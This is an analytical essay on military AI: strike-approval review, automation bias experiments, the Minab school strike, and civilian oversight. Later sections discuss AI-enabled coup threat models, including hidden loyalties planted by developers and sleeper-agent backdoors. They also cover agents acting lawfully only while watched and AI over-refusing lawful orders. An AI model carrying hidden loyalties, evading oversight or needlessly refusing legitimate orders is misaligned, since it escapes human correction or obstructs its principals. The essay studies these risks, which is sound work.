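A person who can see a command's map may still be unable to change what the command does next. Admiral Cooper promised that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that promise does not establish whether the person approving a strike has a real chance to refuse. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, planned a hearing on what military AI means for human rights (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). At the hearing on 16 September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

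### What an approver needs

A major might have to approve or refuse a strike on a building that software has put near the top of that night's list, with a picture, the label "naval headquarters" and a confidence score of 98 percent.

The major needs enough time to open the file and study it. Mysyshyn cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation before it did harm. The major has less time for each file when the list grows faster than the staff who check it.

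The person approving a recommendation also needs information from a source the recommendation did not use. Suppose he doubts the software's label for a building and looks the building up in the intelligence database. If the software took the label from that database, he has only compared the label with its own source. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the town would give him an independent check.

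The score of 98 percent may mean that the building in the picture is almost certainly the one in the database, but it is easy to misread as confidence about who uses the building now. The major therefore has to know what kinds of mistakes the software makes, and when. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Newer models may do much better, but the major still could not judge from an average how far to trust the software on a foggy night. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input can produce very different outputs from statistical AI. Good results on a hundred nights are therefore weaker evidence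 about the next night than they would be with ordinary software.

If a major reviewing a proposed strike can only click "approve" or "reject", his only alternative to that strike is no strike. He might prefer to send a drone for another look, wait until the building is empty or use a smaller weapon, but someone has to have prepared those options. Software that drafts the strike order but not the drone request makes it much easier to strike than to take another look.

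Finally, the commander has to be able to refuse without damaging his career. If he rejects a target that later fires a missile at an American base, his superiors will want to know why, but if he approves a wrong one, he can point to the software's score. Matei and Reed's proposal to measure how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations could add to the pressure to approve if officers came to believe that a low figure counted against them.

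The design of an approval screen can pressure an officer to approve a strike. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene in which an AI system shows an officer how much each minute of delay raises the risk, then starts a 60-second countdown. Nobody in the room has ordered her to approve the strike, but whoever designed the countdown has made refusal feel like negligence.

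### Twenty reviewers and a thousand targets

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and examine every target that the software or the staff nominates. Together they have 14,400 minutes. Suppose also that 5 percent of the nominations are wrong.

| Nominations | Minutes for each | Wrong nominations | Errors left if reviewers catch half | Errors left if reviewers catch a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
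| 1,000 | 14.4 | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 250 | 125 | 225 |

These catch rates are invented, and nobody has published how the real rate changes as reviewers lose time, but they illustrate how little approval alone reveals about the quality of review. If reviewers reject only the errors they catch, they approve 975 of 1,000 nominations in the careful case and 995 in the careless one. A person signs every approval in both cases, so an inspector who only counted signatures would see almost no difference.

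Commanders could hire more reviewers, but they would need 100 to give each of 5,000 nominations the original 14.4 minutes. They could also divide the time unevenly. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are in open desert and take five minutes each, the reviewers have 52 minutes for each of the 200 near civilians. This is probably the best use of a small staff if the reviewers sort the targets correctly, but a mislabeled building may get only five minutes of review.

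More time also does not help reviewers catch errors they have no means of seeing. If 30 of the 50 wrong nominations come from a mistake in a database that everyone uses, even the best reviewers will miss those 30 unless they have another source.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in representative samples totaling 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft. Some then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

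People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. At the September hearing, Chapa called for more AI education across the military and special training for people who work on targeting. The experiment suggests that a short course might not be enough, and might even make officers overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not train anyone, so the experiment cannot prove this.

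*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two smaller experiments that show the bias more clearly. Participants briefly saw aerial images and had to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. An AI system then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to 50. They could not have known that the advice was random.

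None of these people were headquarters officers. Wilcox and Metcalf watched officers use a language model in two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In the first, a team of officers on a course for theatre army staffs planned a campaign in the Pacific. They had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. They had been advised not to use it at the start, because of lessons from earlier experiments, but they asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

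The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The officers noticed the problem about half an hour into play, and one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course. At least one player still treated the software's answer as a reason to carry on, even after the team had found the flaw.

The second exercise supports a weaker conclusion. Army strategists on a basic course had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the software brought up Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf infer that such software cannot reason its way to something outside its data, but the scenario never mentioned Taiwan and the students overlooked it too. The students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the software first recommended, so they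 evidently did not defer to it on everything.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They had no comparison team without the software, and the model dates from 2024. There appears to be no public controlled experiment in which serving officers review realistic strike nominations with a current language model. That would be the most useful test, because the existing results could overstate or understate automation bias in real operations. Officers in an operation have training, and lawyers and colleagues to consult, which may help them catch errors that a volunteer at a computer would miss. But they are also tired and short of time, and a superior may be waiting for the answer. The experiments give good reason to expect some automation bias in a real headquarters, but no basis for estimating how many wrong targets would be approved because of it.

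### What investigators found in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead. Iranian state media reported 182, according to Egypt Independent.

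There is good evidence that the United States carried out the attack. A preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion in March, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), which cites two officials. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the administration at first blamed Iran, but that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. The US government still has not publicly accepted responsibility. By June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

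The school was on land that a naval unit of the Guards had once used. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019 American analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guards facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators regarded the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

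According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so either the image was older or somebody did not recognise what was in it.

Officials told Bloomberg that several other things made the mistake harder to catch. The administration's order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle the target list, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. These specialists map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. No rule required them to review the school, and none did.

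The haste is hard to excuse because the United States chose when to begin the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is different from responding to an attack with no time to plan.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House rejected the finding, which is not binding. A criminal court would require stronger proof.

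Much of this account still depends on anonymous officials. The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Pentagon had apparently not published the report by early December.

### Whether AI contributed to the strike

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected early accusations against AI. Its sources were former military officials and other people familiar with the operation, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. They said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they expected this.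 Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

These accounts can both be true. People had entered the wrong label for the school years earlier and never corrected it, so an AI system did not have to mistake it for a naval base. Maven then received the school along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. The more plausible charge is that people checked less carefully because they thought the software was checking for them.

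According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, however, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If so, some of the software gave the right warning. The platform may not be Maven, which would explain why Bloomberg's sources say no warning came.

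AI may also have mattered because of its speed. Staff once spent hours preparing proposed target lists and checking whether each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News. An analyst with an hour and a recent image would very likely have noticed a football pitch. But the military had years to correct the label without time pressure and did not do so.

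AI therefore probably contributed indirectly, by letting staff work faster and giving some of them false confidence. That judgement could change when the Pentagon publishes its report. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also want an inquiry into a second case, in which US forces reportedly called off an operation to intercept a target after AI-generated falsehoods appeared in the intelligence behind it. The material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

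### AI as a second reviewer

The same strike is also an argument for more AI. People missed a school that commercial satellites had photographed for years. Software could compare every target's label with the latest picture and send doubtful ones to an analyst, and it would check the thousandth target as thoroughly as the first. Palantir has since given Maven tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for signs that a target is unsuitable. One person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence.

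In the example with 50 wrong nominations, reviewers who catch half miss the other 25. If software first catches 60 percent of the errors, 20 reach the reviewers, who miss 10 if they still catch half.

Reviewers may relax once they know about the software. If they now catch only a tenth of the errors that reach them, 18 remain, still fewer than the 25 left without the software. But if the software catches only 40 percent, 27 remain, slightly more than without it. In this example, the software has to catch more than 44 percent of the errors to make up for the reviewers' reduced attention. This calculation holds only if the software and the reviewers miss different things, which is unlikely if both rely on the same outdated picture.

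Automation can lower the error rate and still lead to more mistakes because, as Semafor notes, it increases the number of strikes a military can carry out. If software halves the error rate but commanders strike three times as many targets, they will hit 50 percent more wrong ones. The case for AI review is strongest when commanders use the time it saves to examine doubtful targets more closely.

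### Limits written before the battle

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the Pentagon's National Defense University think a human's final approval comes too late to be the main safeguard. By then the software may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses from the options that are left. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, they propose building the commander's intent and limits into the software beforehand.

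Under their proposal, a commander's aims and the rules for using force become constraints and weights that the software applies to everything it does. They borrow the idea of frequency from signal processing. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the purpose of the mission and political restrictions, and high frequencies for quick reactions to events. If A(f) is what the software would tend to do at each frequency and W(f) is the weight its designers assign, the simplest reading of the proposal is

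S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

where S(f) is what the software actually does. Suppose a drone patrols near a border. Its instruction to stay on its own side changes slowly and keeps a weight of 1. Its tendency to chase a vehicle changes quickly and gets a weight of 0.2 near the border, so the drone rarely gives chase there. Far from the border, the commander could raise that weight to 0.9.

The formula is closer to an analogy than a design. The article uses S(f) to mean the system's behaviour in the text but supervisory constraints under a diagram, and it reports no test. An earlier version, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), is more practical. It also asks for compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, outputs that people can understand, and logs that auditors can examine. Annett and Giordano accept that autonomy can reduce some human errors, and they do not want to abolish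 approval.

Limits written in advance apply to every nomination, however tired the staff are. Before a war, planners can test the limits on old target lists to see which targets they would have excluded. The limits also give reviewers more time for difficult targets, because reviewers no longer have to reject the obviously forbidden ones.

Critics can object that this only moves the judgement to whoever writes the limits. Annett and Giordano largely concede this when they write that authority shifts to "the design and calibration of decision environments". A commander may say he wants to avoid widening the war. An engineer then has to decide, perhaps without the commander's knowledge, whether that means staying five kilometres from a border or fifty, and whether a neutral country's tanker is off limits.

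The objection correctly identifies where the judgement moves, but it does not show that the judgement gets worse. A staff also makes such choices when it sets a ranking weight, as does a tired officer who applies a vague order. Other people can at least question a written limit. The limit becomes dangerous if the commander does not understand it or cannot change it when the battle develops unexpectedly.

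A rule against striking any building without a recent picture could have stopped the Minab attack. The rule would have had to block the strike until a named senior officer lifted the restriction, because staff reportedly ignored the warnings they already had. A rule against striking schools would not have helped, because the database did not list a school there. On the first night of a war, requiring recent pictures might also protect hundreds of real military sites. Deciding how many of those sites to spare for the sake of a few possible schools is as much a political question as a technical one.

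### What approval cannot establish

If every reviewer has the time, information, understanding, alternatives and freedom he needs, and makes no mistakes, each approved target will be lawful and correctly identified. The strikes together may still amount to a larger war than the President wanted, because no reviewer is responsible for deciding how many are enough. Each reviewer compares targets with criteria he was given. If a general wrote those criteria and the Secretary of Defense never saw them, even careful reviewers will be carrying out the general's policy.

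Civilians made some of the most important choices before the Minab strike. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and the Secretary cut the staff who might have questioned the target. The executive therefore had considerable control over the conditions in which officers approved the strike. Better approval by those officers might have saved the school, but it would not have given Congress a say over the pace of the assault or the staff cuts.

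Careful approval also does not ensure that civilians can find out afterwards what went wrong. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to find out whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee no longer met. Federal law requires the Pentagon to run a centre for this work.

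In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in the Minab strike, and the Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections, although officials said the investigation had been nearly finished for months.

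The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so it can decide when the 30 days begin.

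## Orders that need fewer people to carry them out

An officer who reviews a strike may refuse it because the target is wrong or because nobody had the right to order it. A country depends on the second kind of refusal when a leader tries to turn the armed forces against its own institutions. No leader can occupy a parliament alone. Somebody has to pass on the order, open the armoury, fly the helicopters and guard the doors, and any of them might decline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters who can abandon them. If an AI system does the supporters' work, they lose the chance to refuse it.

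This check constrains a government long before anyone plans a coup. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a government risks being overthrown if it antagonises its security forces too much or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because those forces could remove it themselves or let somebody else do so.

### The duty to refuse

Armed forces generally expect their members to obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones, meaning orders that a person of ordinary sense would recognise as criminal. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, gives the example of an order to commit torture.

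American military law has no provision that exactly defines an unlawful order, and no criminal penalty backs a general duty to disobey one, according to another article in Lawfare. But a soldier who commits a crime on orders can be guilty of the crime itself. Under Rule 916(d) of the rules for courts-martial, quoted in a third Lawfare article, following orders is a defense unless the soldier knew the orders were unlawful or any sensible person would have known.

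A soldier who refuses also takes a risk, because a court may later decide that the order was lawful. The Orders Project (2025), which puts American service members in touch with lawyers, calls this balancing act "daunting". Soldiers in combat often have no time to make fine legal distinctions, as War on the Rocks notes, so in practice the duty covers only the clearest cases. The duty also depends on the soldier knowing what an order is for. A technician who approves a routine request for fuel has no reason to refuse if he doesn't know where the aircraft are going.

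### A refusal in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a vote. The troops' helicopters needed permission to fly over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, more than an hour after the declaration, and at 01:02 the lawmakers who had reached the building voted to end martial law.

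Nobody can say whether the vote would have failed without Kim, because other people also slowed the operation. Citizens blocked the soldiers with their bare hands and the soldiers hesitated, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. The head of the special forces had sent troops to the Assembly, but he said he had defied the defence minister's order to drag lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). He said this two days after martial law failed, when he had good reason to distance himself from it.

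It can be hard to tell afterwards who refused. Won also praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told his troops not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly, but special prosecutors indicted him in August 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, they say he had sent soldiers with batons towards the Assembly and did not immediately withdraw them when ordered to remove lawmakers. An earlier prosecutor had judged the same conduct to be passive or a refusal. Cho's lawyers say he thought it was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill.

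Several officers that night seem to have obeyed some orders, ignored others and stalled over the rest. Stalling is useful to a soldier who suspects an order is wrong but isn't sure enough to defy it. Software probably wouldn't stall unless someone had designed it to, since a program normally either carries out a task or rejects it.

### Compliance in Beijing

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, received an order to send 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armoured vehicles into Beijing, where huge crowds were demonstrating for democracy. Xu said he could not carry it out, because good and bad people would be mixed together in such an operation. He told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him. Under pressure, he then telephoned the order to his army's political commissar. At his court-martial he said that the unit should carry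 out the order, although he was unwilling to take part himself, according to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

The 38th Group Army entered Beijing without Xu. NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts that troops opened fire on civilians on 3 and 4 June. A few other units held back, but enough obeyed to carry out the crackdown. Xu was far more senior than Colonel Kim and took a greater personal risk, yet his refusal changed little because his superiors could quickly replace him. Kim delayed the helicopters in Seoul for 40 minutes, when even a short delay mattered.

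### How many people have to comply

Suppose a leader needs n people to carry out an order, and each independently refuses with probability 0.05. The probability that all of them comply is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 for five people and 0.006 for a hundred. If AI lets a leader do with five people what used to take a hundred, an order that at least one person would almost certainly have refused will probably be carried out without any refusals.

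But soldiers watch one another, hear the same explanation from the same commander, and worry about being the only one to disobey, so they do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they tend to join whichever side they expect to win. One visible refusal can therefore persuade others to refuse, and a confident radio broadcast can persuade them to comply.

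A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the commander's explanation convinces people half the time. Each person refuses with probability 0.01 when it does and 0.09 when it doesn't, so the average is still 0.05.

| How people decide | All of five comply | All of a hundred comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 0.77 | 0.006 |
| All hear the same explanation, which may or may not convince them | 0.79 | 0.18 |
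| All copy the first person | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If everyone copies the first person, a large force provides no more protection than a small one. A large force also provides little protection if the leader can manage without the people who refuse. Even if everyone decides independently, the probability that at least 90 of the hundred will comply is about 0.99. Numbers therefore matter most when the leader needs nearly everyone, or when someone who might refuse holds a post that the leader can't easily bypass.

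A leader who needs fewer people can also choose them more carefully. He might find five loyal supporters who each have only a 0.5% chance of refusing, which makes the chance that all five comply about 98%. He could hardly vet a hundred people that well, and one of them might warn somebody. A smaller headquarters staff has the same effect to a lesser degree, since fewer people see the plan.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

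The worry that machines could replace reluctant soldiers is older than today's AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take over the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

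In their account, a head of government or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems, so that nobody whose help he needed could refuse. He could insist that the systems obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. A developer could also give an AI system a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests and acts on that loyalty once the armed forces depend on it. Or a few people in a company or a government might have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to gain power before others could respond.

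*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that governments have little oversight of the AI that companies use internally, which makes it easier for a small group to act secretly and fast.

| Step in the argument | What exists now | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable personnel | Software that does staff work, and drones that need few operators | Machines that can take and hold a capital with hardly any human help |
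| Loyalty to one person | Systems that mostly follow whoever controls their instructions | An automated force that obeys one leader against everybody else |
| Hidden loyalties | Experiments in which researchers planted hidden behaviour in language models | A secret loyalty that survives military testing and can guide a seizure of power |
| Exclusive access | Companies that use new models before they release them | A lead so large that no government or rival can counter it |

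Experiments have shown hidden behaviour in language models, but the evidence is limited. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than being loyal, because a loyal system would have to work out what serves its master in situations nobody had foreseen.

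The argument's most dramatic steps therefore depend on forecasts, but one modest part does not. Software that automatically approved every military flight over Seoul would have prevented Colonel Kim's refusal in 2024, and engineers could have built it decades ago. Armed forces automate such approvals because they are routine. The person who gave them may have refused nothing for years, so a ministry that counted only the hours saved would not notice that it had removed a check.

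*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how AI surveillance could help a government predict and break up protests. Troops might then never face a crowd like the one that made soldiers hesitate in Seoul.

There are reasons to be less alarmed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the coup paper observes that a leader who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and would have few people left to control it if it turned on him. That might deter a cautious leader, though people who attempt coups tend not to be cautious. Human soldiers are also an unreliable safeguard. Since 1950 they have taken part in hundreds of coup attempts, usually because they obeyed their own officers, and a machine that refused to take part would have been an improvement.

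### Whose orders the system obeys

In 1999, Pakistan's army overthrew a prime minister who had lawfully dismissed its chief. Software that obeyed only the prime minister might have stopped that coup. But when South Korea's president tried to shut down the legislature in 2024, software that obeyed only him would have helped him do it. Both officers and elected civilians can threaten civilian control, and half of that control belongs to the legislature, so obedience to the executive is not enough to preserve it.

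South Korea's courts took a similar view of the people who obeyed Yoon. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a trial court convicted him of insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. The trial judges held that although martial law is a constitutional power, Yoon had no immunity for using it to stop the Assembly from working, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. AFP's *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights* (2026) reports that he was still appealing in December.

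The trial court also sentenced the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to 12 years in prison. Won credits him with not helping to arrest lawmakers, but he had sent police to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed him from office because he had carried out the president's orders while clearly knowing they were unlawful, according to an AP report in Newsday. An AI system trained to do whatever the president ordered would also have sent the police, and it would have helped arrest lawmakers if ordered to.

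### Software that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to break core constitutional and criminal law even on a direct order. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They argue that punishing officials afterwards is not enough, because legal immunity often protects both the officials and the state. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that governments should verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with power.

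Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read and reason about statutes with some reliability. An agent could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They focus mainly on future agents that match human experts at any computer task, not the less reliable ones available when they wrote.

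If the proposal worked, it could provide a stronger check than people do. An agent has no pension to lose, cannot be court-martialed and need not be swayed by its comrades' opinions. A well-trained agent might refuse an unlawful order with probability 0.95, compared with 0.05 for each person in the earlier example.

A hundred AI agents that run on the same model don't judge an order independently, just as soldiers don't when they all copy the first one to respond. One mistake in training could make all the agents comply with an order they should refuse. Anyone who can replace or retrain the model can also change all their responses at once. To do the same to an army of people, a leader would have to persuade or dismiss thousands of them, and the rest would notice.

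It is also hard to know whether the training has worked. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without treating them as legal persons, but doubts that present methods can make them obey reliably. An agent might behave lawfully while examiners are watching and stop when oversight weakens. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), who are among the idea's proponents, describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

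Even an honest agent has to decide what the law is. South Korean judges took more than a year to convict Yoon, even with witnesses and documents in front of them. An agent in the airspace office would have had minutes, and the president's lawyers would have told it that martial law was a constitutional power. Colonel Kim applied a simpler rule, that a flight needs a clear purpose, which didn't require him to settle that question. Software could apply the same rule, but it would fail if the pilots lied, so someone would need a way to check their answer.

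### More signatures, and people who keep the machines running

Another safeguard is to require several people to authorise certain orders. If three people from the same chain of command each had a 0.05 probability of refusing an unlawful order, all three would approve it with probability 0.86. If they came from separate institutions and each refused with probability 0.5, that would fall to 0.13. The safeguard therefore depends more on who the three people are than on their number. They also have no real veto if the president can dismiss all of them at will.

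Requiring all three to approve an order can also delay or block a lawful response in an emergency, because one of them may be asleep, frightened or hostile to the government. The requirement makes sense for orders to send troops into a legislature, which seldom have to be carried out within minutes, but not for orders to shoot down a missile.

A more hopeful reply is that automated forces will still need people to repair the drones, load their weapons and keep the data centres running. Such people have defeated a coup before. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Workers went on a general strike, many civil servants refused to cooperate, and the new regime collapsed after about four days.

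A machine that needs no food or sleep can do a lot in four days, which is how long the Kapp Putsch lasted in Berlin in 1920. Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in South Korea in 2024 lasted about six hours. A mechanic who refuels a drone on Monday cannot withhold his help from an order it receives on Tuesday, unless it has to return to him first. Dependence on maintenance crews is therefore a greater obstacle to holding power than to seizing it. The Berlin strikers also had the advantage that nobody else could do their work, but that might change. If AI ran the ministries, a refusal by civil servants would matter much less.

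### When software refuses a lawful order

The opposite worry is that software able to refuse orders takes decisions away from elected leaders. A president has the right to give an order that is lawful but unwise. Soldiers sometimes mistake unwise orders for unlawful ones, as some of the veterans surveyed in 2013 seem to have done. Software could make the same mistake, and a company's training choices could then override an elected government, as a limit in a supplier's contract could.

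Wrong refusals could easily outnumber right ones, because most orders are lawful. Suppose an armed force gives 10,000 orders, of which one is unlawful. An AI agent that refuses 95 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones will probably stop the unlawful order, but it will also stop about 100 lawful ones. Some of those might be requests for ammunition from a unit under attack. Commanders would soon demand, with good reason, a way to switch the refusals off.

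One remedy is to let software refuse only a few kinds of order, such as orders to use force against a legislature, a court or election officials. Refusals would then hardly ever interrupt ordinary operations. But troops are sometimes sent to a legislature to protect it. When a crowd stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the National Guard arrived only after hours of delay, and a system that refused to send soldiers there would have made things worse. The order to send them would have looked much like Yoon's, but it differed in its purpose and in whether the lawmakers wanted the soldiers there.

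Somebody therefore has to be able to overrule the software when it refuses an order. If the president can do it alone, the software restrains everybody except him. If nobody can, the software makes the final decision on the use of force, an authority no constitution gives it. It would be better for the software to halt the order, notify people outside the executive, and proceed only if one of them confirms it. For troops on their way to a parliament, that person could be its speaker. The speaker would have blocked the deployment in Seoul in 2024 and, if reachable, approved sending the Guard in Washington in 2021.

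## How legislatures, civilian officials and contracts can limit an AI command system

If a deployment requires confirmation by the speaker of parliament, the speaker can stop it before the troops receive the order. Legislatures and civilian officials can use most of their existing tools only earlier, when a military buys a system, or later, when someone reviews what the system did.

### Money, reports and inspectors

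Congress authorises defence programmes in one annual law and funds them in another. In either law, it can reject a system, or allow it but bar spending on a particular use. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme for finding terrorists by searching large collections of personal records, and closed the office that ran it. But Congress made an exception for foreign intelligence, and several of the projects continued under new names at a research office linked to the National Security Agency. A funding ban can stop software before anyone depends on it, but software is much easier to rename and move than a warship. A headquarters may also pay for software out of its general operating budget, which leaves lawmakers no separate sum to cut.

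Congress can also require reports. Under recent defence acts, the Department of Defense has to tell the armed services committees when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons or waives the review it requires. It also has to list each year the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports cannot stop a weapon, but a committee that objects can respond in the next budget. The department can weaken the requirement by sending a report late, classifying it or reading the definitions narrowly. Maven ranks targets but isn't a weapon, so the annual list would probably leave it out.

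The Pentagon's inspector general investigates after the event, often in response to a complaint. The inspector general can demand records and publish findings over a commander's objections, but cannot halt an operation. The Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry that touches on sensitive operational plans or intelligence, which would cover most questions about targeting software in wartime, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The President can also remove the inspector general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

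### Testing and legal review

A large weapons programme normally cannot go into full production until it has passed realistic tests under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. This gives a civilian outside the programme the power to cause an expensive delay. That power is weaker over software, which may never reach full production because its makers change it every few weeks. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the testing office's staff by about half.

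Military lawyers review new weapons before the department buys them, and advise commanders on particular strikes. A review can stop a weapon that is unlawful in itself, such as one that nobody can aim at a military target. It is less suited to ranking software, because changing the weights may make a lawful system reckless. The commander makes the final decision on a strike, so a lawyer's influence depends on feeling free to object. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

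### Directive 3000.09

Approval by senior officials is the main American safeguard for autonomous weapons. The Defense Department set the rules in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

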